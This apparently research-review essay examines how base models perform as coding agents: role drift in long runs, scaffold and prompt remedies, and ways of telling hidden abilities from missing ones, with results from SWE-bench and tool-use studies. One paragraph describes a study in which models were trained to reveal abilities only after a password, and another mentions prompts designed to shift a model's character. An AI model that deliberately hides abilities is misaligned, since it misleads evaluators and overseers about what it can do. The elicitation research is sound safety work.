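No published test appears to track a base model's role over a long agent run. The best indirect evidence comes from the runs of Qin and colleagues, in which two base models fixed more than a third of the bugs within 30 steps, so they must have kept to the agent's role well enough to do that. But success rates don't show how many of the other runs failed because the model drifted from its role, and 30 steps is short for a modern agent. A direct test could take one long transcript, replace its mistakes with correct steps, and compare the probability that a base model gives to a good next action after the original and the corrected version.

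In tuned models, drift depends strongly on the subject of the conversation. Lu and colleagues held conversations of up to 15 turns with three tuned models and measured how far each moved from its usual assistant role. The models stayed close to it when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The latest user message predicted a model's position well, but predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models in these conversations therefore drifted more in response to what had just been said than steadily over time. In an agent loop, the latest message is usually tool output, so opening a file full of forum posts could affect the role more than the number of steps does.

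Models can drift from their role during long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models at various points in such sessions, one of which ran for 9,643 agent steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes were mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, so they don't necessarily mean that the models wrote worse code.

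A long run may also weaken the effect of the original instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B drifted noticeably within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a proposed cause called attention decay, in which the instructions lose influence as the text grows. This could affect base models too, because a description of the agent at the top of a transcript becomes a smaller share of what the model reads. Attention decay would cause drift even in a run without errors.

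### Restating the role

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of its role. In *ContextEcho*, a prompt that anchored the assistant role brought all 23 models closer to their usual manner, but all of them had been trained to follow instructions. For a base model, a line such as "You are a careful engineer" is just more text, and it may not fit a technical log. A heading such as "Work log of a senior engineer" would be more natural.

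If a better opening raised the engineer's starting probability from 0.9 to 0.99, the arithmetic above would put it at 0.61 after two mistakes, instead of 0.12, and at 0.16 after three. The better opening would therefore make up for roughly one extra mistake. Repeating the same heading later probably helps less, because it adds no new information about the author, although it may offset attention decay.

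Examples of good work are probably stronger evidence than a description. Marks and colleagues mention an early method that turned a pretrained model into a rough assistant by placing fourteen helpful conversations before the user's request. Besides showing the format, ASAP's reference prefix may help in the same way.

A more direct method is to adjust the model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues kept tuned models from moving too far along the direction that separates the assistant from other roles. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts designed to change the model's character, without lowering scores on four ability tests. A base model has no usual position along that direction, so developers would first have to choose one, perhaps based on transcripts of competent agents.

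### Removing errors and shortening the transcript

If mistakes in the transcript lead to more mistakes, a scaffold can try to remove them. In the running-total task, fully correcting the history made answers at turn 100 much more accurate, but the experimenters knew every correct answer. An agent's scaffold can usually detect only that a command failed, so it would miss a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

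Removing a step can also make the transcript inaccurate. If the model has damaged a file, deleting the edit from the transcript doesn't repair the file, and the next observation may make no sense. The scaffold has to either undo the edit too or describe it briefly. Even a harmless failed search is useful to keep, since it shows where the answer isn't.

Sinha and colleagues also tried showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. The shorter the history, the longer the model stayed accurate. The method suits their task unusually well, because each answer depends only on the last total and the new number. A coding agent, however, needs a record of which files it has read and what it has changed. A base model also needs the task and some examples of the format, so a scaffold should keep the start of the transcript and cut from the middle.

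Summarizing the context keeps more information than truncating it, but a summary written by the drifting model may also keep that model's tone and wrong assumptions. *ContextEcho* found that compacting the context did not reliably restore a tuned model's usual role.

Asking the model to check its own work was less successful. When Gemma3 models had to verify the running total at every turn, they did better at first, then failed sooner because the checks filled their context. The Qwen3 models that reasoned at length hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes in the checks.

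### Training on the model's own runs

Training can address the causes that a scaffold can only work around. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in their setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusions and leads to the best strategy. In the card game, if each new model is trained on the winning games of the previous one, it learns to predict better players, and the share of games that start with a diamond rises from one third to one half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

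The feedback from the game is essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that simply learns from its own text, mixed into a web corpus, will confirm its own delusions. Training on recordings of experts doesn't solve the problem in general either, because the recordings leave out what the expert knew. The agent trajectories that developers now add to pretraining have the same limitation. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and, at each step, training it toward what an informed expert would have done in the same position. The training would then include expert responses to the model's mistakes, which recordings of successful runs rarely contain.

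Training a model on its own runs can also fail. When Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on all of its runs with Python, the training was unstable, and the model scored 20.8 percent on AIME, slightly below the 22.1 percent of a model trained without tools. They then excluded every run containing a void turn from the training update.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B with Python | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
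|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Least probable tokens left out | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Run stopped at a void turn but still included | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Runs with a void turn left out | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Leaving the whole run out of training had by far the largest effect. A run that collapses in its fourth turn gets a low reward, so training on it also makes its three good turns less likely. Leaving out only the least probable tokens hardly helped, which is some evidence against the claim that those tokens are the root of the problem. Xue and colleagues argue that the probability threshold is hard to set and that this method still penalizes the good turns.

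A model may be able to learn some of what it needs to keep its role without training on its own runs. In the OLMo-3 models that G. and Lindsey tested, the ability to tell their own text from others' first appeared after fine-tuning on ready-made examples. They suspect this ability comes from training only on the assistant's turns, which singles out one speaker in the transcript in a way that pretraining does not.

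## What still goes wrong when the scaffold fits the model?

ASAP tested base models in a scaffold built for them. It used the layout that did best in its trials and let each model continue another agent's first steps, but the best two base models still left more than 60 percent of the bugs unfixed. The models may be unable to fix those bugs, or they may be able to but need a different kind of help.

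A success rate can't separate these explanations. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability can look just like a missing one if an evaluator compares only the models' behavior. Measuring how much help a model needs to stop failing is more informative.

### A graded test

An evaluator can try a series of remedies, starting with the slightest, and note which one removes the failure.

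| Remedy | What it shows if the failure disappears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Different decoding or parsing | A usable action was already in the model's text, or close to it | Whether the action was a good one |
| Examples in the prompt | The model can pick up the convention from context | Whether the examples also gave hints about the task |
| Repeated sampling | A correct run has a reasonable probability | Whether anyone could pick out the correct run |
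| Light fine-tuning | A little training is enough | Whether the training revealed the ability or taught it |
| More pretraining or extensive reinforcement learning | The training supplied something that the other remedies did not | Which part of the training did it, and whether a better prompt would have worked |

If a base model never reruns the tests after editing a file, the evaluator would first check that the parser isn't discarding the test command. Next, the evaluator could add to the prompt a run from another project in which an agent edits, tests and edits again. If that doesn't help, the evaluator could sample many runs and check whether any of them rerun the tests, and only then train the model.

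Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to put prompts, training examples and changed weights on one scale. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model to reach a score of $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

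The program's length includes any prompt, examples or weight changes it carries, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. On mathematics, translation and instruction following, a program of about 151 kilobytes was sometimes enough for strong performance. Pretrained checkpoints could do well, but typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. Post-trained checkpoints reached the same scores with far shorter programs. A model can therefore have an ability after pretraining but still need a long program to use it well.

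These lengths are only upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The graded test has the same limit, since a good prompt may exist even if the evaluator fails to find it.

Repeated sampling is hard to place on this scale. Picking one success out of eight runs takes up to three bits of information per task. A benchmark's hidden tests supply that information, but a user without such tests has to get it elsewhere.

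In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only after a password, then tried several ways to bring out those abilities without it. A summary of the paper reports that fine-tuning worked best, while giving examples in the prompt and supplying the first words of the answer worked moderately well. An ability may therefore be present even if examples don't fully reveal it. Ordinary base models aren't trained to hide abilities, though, so prompts may work better on them.

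### Two tokens that nearly double a score

Fixing the first one or two tokens of a base model's answer and letting the model write the rest can sometimes replace a good deal of reinforcement learning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", its score on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72 to 87 percent.

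The opening contains no instructions or examples. To find it, Wang and colleagues listed the model's 20 most likely openings on 30 training problems. They then chose the opening that produced the most agreement among repeated answers, so they didn't need an answer key.

If $c$ is the opening, $y$ the rest of the answer and $x$ the problem, the model's probability for the whole answer is

$$P(c,y\mid x)=P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c).$$

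Reinforcement learning mainly changed how often these models opened with the cue. The probability of opening with "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and the probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. After the first two tokens, the models made similar predictions before and after training when given the same text. Longer answers explain only part of the advantage of answers with the cue, which also did better when Wang and colleagues cut all answers to the same length.

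The cue works because "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo-3-7B's midtraining data. Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated the midtraining. Answers that began with "Chicken" then scored 37.2 percent, up from 2.4 percent with the unedited data and close to the 38.3 percent for answers that began with "Okay".

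ASAP's layout may work partly in the same way, by resembling the start of a document that usually contains competent work. That would help explain why the same model did so much worse in JSON. But these experiments all measured single answers to math and programming problems, and nobody has tried such cues in an agent loop.

A cue might also work less well in an agent's later thoughts. In one test, inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 38 percent to about 70 percent, but inserting it in the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 percent. An agent's later thoughts also come after a lot of text, but each one starts fresh under its own heading, so the same drop may not occur.

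Not every base model has such a cue. Wang and colleagues found none for Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tried. Olmo-3-7B had seen many examples of written-out reasoning in midtraining, so its result shows how easily an ability can be hidden, but not that every base model has it.

### Solved once in eight attempts

Repeated runs of agents show a similar pattern. The next table gives Qin and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified with ASAP's version of SWE-agent.

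| Base model | Solved per attempt (percent) | Solved at least once in eight (percent) | Solved in all eight (tasks out of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 |

The weakest models solved more than three times as many tasks in eight attempts as in one, so their single-attempt scores evidently understate what they can do. The two strongest models solved about 1.6 times as many, but still failed all eight attempts on about 40 percent of the tasks.

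A model that fails a task eight times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 2 percent per attempt, it has an 85 percent chance of failing all eight attempts and a 27 percent chance of failing all of 64. MiMo-V2.5's score was still rising when the runs ended at eight attempts. It rose by 7.3 points from two attempts to four and by 5.6 points from four to eight.

Repeated sampling can also show how a bad layout causes failures. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to use JSON, it succeeded in 13 of 300 runs on 100 tasks, each time on a different task. In Markdown and XML, it had 99 successes spread over 50 tasks. The JSON successes look almost like a random draw from the tasks the model could solve, so faulty formatting probably ended most of the other JSON runs, whatever the task.

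Sampling more runs doesn't help when each run is too short for the task. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. An agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so no number of attempts with one search each can replace one attempt with two. They therefore vary the number of attempts and the number of searches separately. Similarly, if a bug takes 40 steps to fix, eight more runs under ASAP's 30-step limit won't help.

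They also tested whether reinforcement learning lets an agent solve questions it could not solve before. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call the base even though it is a tuned model. They gave it 100 two-step questions and 64 attempts at each, with up to five searches per attempt. It solved 77 at least once. After reinforcement learning on 200 problems it solved 81, and after fine-tuning on expert runs for the same problems it solved 73.

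Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. The evidence is thin, because the trained agent gained the ability to solve only five questions and lost it on one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Their analysis also suggests that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the model already used. In that case, some questions may have gone from a tiny chance of success to a slightly larger one. The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning is more convincing. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned one never did, and the reverse happened once.

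### What light fine-tuning reveals

If neither prompts nor repeated attempts remove a failure, the next remedy is a little training. Its results are the hardest to interpret, because the training examples may contain what the model was missing.

Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Let $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ be the model's error on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and let $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ be the finished model's average error on new examples. The excess description length is

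$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\bigr].$$

Suppose the error starts at 3 bits per example and ends at 1. If it drops to its final level within ten examples, the model has absorbed at most about 20 bits. If it falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the total is about 10,000 bits. The final scores could be the same, but in the first case the model probably had the ability already.

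*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and a single example was sometimes enough to reach much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny share of the model.

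Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a format causes a short burst of progress that is separate from gaining an ability, so a fast early improvement may not mean that the model can do the task. For an agent, the tags around every command are easy to learn and could account for much of the early drop in error, so it would be better to measure the error on the commands themselves.

### The same 70,000 examples for four models

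Qin and colleagues' results for repeated attempts help explain why their light fine-tuning improved the two weaker models much more than the two stronger ones.

| Base model | ASAP, one attempt | ASAP, eight attempts | Fine-tuned, one attempt | Fine-tuned, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 18.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 24.6 | 37.6 |
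| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 37.5 | 53.2 |

*Percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at least once.*

The two weaker models solved more tasks in three attempts after fine-tuning than in eight before it, so the training did more than make them reliable on tasks they could already solve occasionally. Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed. After training, it solved 37.6 percent of tasks in three attempts, which lies between its untrained scores for two attempts (30.6 percent) and four (38.8 percent).

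The fine-tuned models ran in SWE-agent without ASAP's changes, so the scaffold changed along with the weights, and part of the weaker models' gain may still come from the scaffold. Running the fine-tuned models in ASAP as well would separate the effects of training and scaffold.

The size of the training set doesn't answer the question either. A set of 70,000 examples is large by the standard of *Bits That Count*, but a model may have needed only the first hundred. Testing the model after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples would show whether its score jumped early or rose slowly.

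### Learning the task or the names of the buttons

A model can also improve in a particular scaffold without getting much better at the task. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* by renaming an environment's actions. In a simulated online shop, for example, "click" became "press". The prompt listed the new names with full descriptions, and everything else stayed the same.

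AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on recorded runs from the benchmark, scored 61.2 in the shop with the original names. Its score fell to 4.4 when the names were replaced with synonyms and to 3.1 when they were replaced with meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on these runs, scored slightly higher with the new names than with the original ones.

Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned several models themselves, so they could compare each model before and after training.

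| Model and environment | Before, original names | Before, synonyms | After, original names | After, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, online shop | 9.6 | 9.4 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, science simulator | 60.1 | 55.3 | 86.2 | 67.1 |
| Gemma3-12B, household tasks | 22.5 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, household tasks | 7.5 | 7.0 | 30.5 | 10.5 |

After the names were changed, nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning remained in the shop, a little under half remained in the science simulator, and much less remained in the household tasks. Fine-tuning on trajectories therefore teaches both the task and the interface, in proportions that vary by environment. Gu and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to learn what an action does when there are few actions and many examples of each.

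New names can also make a task harder for models without this training. GPT-5-mini's score in the shop fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when meaningless symbols replaced the names, so the comparison with synonyms is safer.

The fine-tuned agents kept using the old names even after error messages. In one run, the environment returned an error with the instruction to use "press" instead of "click", and the agent wrote "click" again. Gumaan's experiments showed that a model is more likely to repeat a failed call when that call is in the transcript. Here, training had made the old name likely before the first failure. Base models that saw many trajectories in pretraining may have picked up the same habit, which could be one reason their scores depend on the scaffold.

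An evaluator who fine-tunes a base model could use this method. If the model's score collapses when the scaffold's commands are renamed, the model mainly learned the interface during training.

### An ability behind a broken format

Training can also break a model's output format while leaving the underlying ability largely intact. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to use tools over several turns. Stray tool tags had begun to appear in ordinary answers by the time its score suddenly fell to zero. Eventually the model wrote little more than the tag that opens a tool call, followed directly by the end-of-turn token.

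Hao and colleagues then tested different versions of the model on another benchmark, ACEBench, in two formats for tool calls.

| Version of the model | Qwen's own format | ACEBench's format |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 | 0.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model kept almost all of its ability to use tools in one format, but an evaluator who used only the other format, Qwen's, would have concluded that the training had destroyed that ability. Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite result, and the model failed completely in the format that was not part of the training.

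The evidence covers mostly short tasks. In ACEBench's format, every version of the model, including the one before training, scored zero on the multi-turn questions, so the result doesn't show that an ability to work over many turns survived the collapse. Reinforcement learning also didn't add anything, since the model's score dropped slightly in ACEBench's format and fell to zero in Qwen's.

Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on failed tasks made training more stable. On the multi-turn benchmark used in training, the best method of this kind raised the model's average from 3.5 to 25.75 percent, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it to zero. Hao and colleagues think a reward for the final result gives too little guidance on the structure of a tool call.

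Researchers should test a base model in a second format before drawing strong conclusions from a score of zero, such as the five zeros in the study by Yu and colleagues.

### One model through five stages of pretraining

The last remedy in the graded test is more pretraining. Qin and colleagues ran each checkpoint of their internal 30-billion-parameter model eight times on every SWE-bench Verified task.

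| End of stage | What the stage added | Context length (tokens) | Bugs fixed per attempt (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Questions and answers, instruction data, falling learning rate | 8,000 | 10.15 |
| 3 | Agent trajectories, longer context | 32,000 | 27.30 |
| 4 | Longer context, more trajectories | 128,000 | 29.95 |
| 5 | Longer context, more trajectories | 256,000 | 30.65 |

Stage 2 mostly fixed the format. By the end of that stage, the parser could read over 99 percent of the model's turns, and 97 percent of the model's tool calls were valid, so a better parser could have helped very little. The model also opened relevant files more often than after stage 1, but it still solved only about one task in ten.

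In stage 3, the format stayed about as good as before and the work improved. The model edited source files on its own in 42.86 percent of runs and actively tested its work in 65.64 percent. The share of bugs fixed reached 22.95 percent two thirds of the way through the stage. Over the last third, that share rose by another 4.35 points, while the combined score on the usual tests of knowledge, mathematics and code rose by only 0.09 points, too little to reveal the improvement.

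The trajectories may not account for the whole jump, because stage 3 also lengthened the context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues used an extrapolation method to let the stage 2 model read longer transcripts, but the model might still have lost track of a long run even if it knew how to fix the bug. Stages 4 and 5 lengthened the context much further and brought only small gains, which suggests that 32,000 tokens were nearly enough but doesn't show how much the increase in stage 3 contributed.

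In a smaller experiment with the context length fixed at 4,096 tokens, Sun, Li and Cheng (2026, *SPT*) midtrained early pretraining checkpoints on different kinds of data, using the same number of tokens each time. They then fine-tuned all the checkpoints on function calls in the same way. The table shows the average of four tool-use benchmarks for OLMo-3-7B.

| Midtraining data | Average score |
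|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| General text | 33.3 |
| Agent trajectories | 44.1 |
| Skill packages | 53.5 |

Trajectories helped without any increase in context length, so they probably contributed to the stage 3 jump too. The experiment can't show how much, because the benchmarks were mostly short and the scores come from models that had already been fine-tuned.

The skill packages did even better. These are written instructions for agents, often with scripts, templates and reference files, that explain how to do a kind of task without recording any particular run. Much of what a base model lacks may therefore be knowledge of how to do a task, which it can learn from text that doesn't look like an agent's transcript.

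It is also unclear whether the stage 2 model needed so much more training. Its successor did better at every number of attempts that Qin and colleagues tried, so it had gained more than reliability on the same tasks. But they did not fine-tune the stage 2 checkpoint. If a few hundred examples had brought it close to 27 percent, the checkpoint would already have had most of the ability. Two more training runs could separate the causes of the jump, one with long documents but no trajectories and one with short trajectories and no increase in context.

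### What happens after a failed test

Even the strongest base models often fail to act on signs that something has gone wrong. Qin and colleagues compared how two of these models behaved during runs with how their tuned versions behaved.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tuned | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a valid edit to source code | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
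| Actively tested its work | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Made another valid edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Changed exactly the right set of files | 44.92 | 61.05 | 57.42 | 72.09 |

*All figures are percentages.*

Both base models usually tested their work, but they made another valid edit after a failed test only about half as often as their tuned versions. The different scaffolds may explain part of the gap, since ASAP allows only 30 steps and a base model whose test fails at step 29 has little chance to try again. The tuned models had this problem too, and MiMo's made no valid second edit in more than 40 percent of cases.

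The graded test would be easy to apply here. ASAP's short reference prefix is unlikely to show an agent recovering from a failed test. An evaluator could add a short example of such a recovery from another project to see whether the base model only lacks the pattern. They could also sample 20 continuations from the point where a test has just failed. If several contain a good repair, the model can recover but doesn't do so reliably.

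A base model's own earlier actions may also contribute to its failures. Several base models wrote correct fixes when Yu and colleagues had them continue successful runs by stronger agents. A model that has just broken something itself has a worse transcript to continue. Comparing how the model responds to a failed test in its own run and in a tuned agent's run would show how much this matters.

### Two models that fail in different ways

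The same two base models failed in different ways. In 300 runs each on the same 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B left a wrong patch in 42.7 percent of runs and an empty one in 24.3 percent. MiMo-V2.5 left an empty patch more often than a wrong one, in 33.7 percent of runs compared with 24.3 percent.

Qwen's wrong patches were larger than MiMo's, with a median of 16 changed lines compared with 11. Nineteen of them changed no product code, compared with 5 of MiMo's. Qin and colleagues read the failures and found that Qwen often edited the wrong layer of the program, implemented only part of the required behavior, or changed more than it needed to.

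Qwen also broke working features in 44 runs, compared with 20 for MiMo. Most of that difference is because Qwen produced more wrong patches. Its wrong patches were only somewhat more likely to break something, at about 34 percent compared with 27 percent for MiMo's.

These profiles call for different remedies. A scaffold can reject an empty patch, but it can't easily detect an edit in the wrong layer of a program. Qin and colleagues suggest training Qwen to prefer small, correct patches over broad ones, and training MiMo to move from a limited search to a definite hypothesis and an edit.

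MiMo's existing runs could already show whether so much training is necessary. If it fixed many of the same bugs in other attempts, it was able to fix them but failed to commit to an edit. If it made no edit nearly every time, or made edits that were wrong, editing sooner would probably not be enough.
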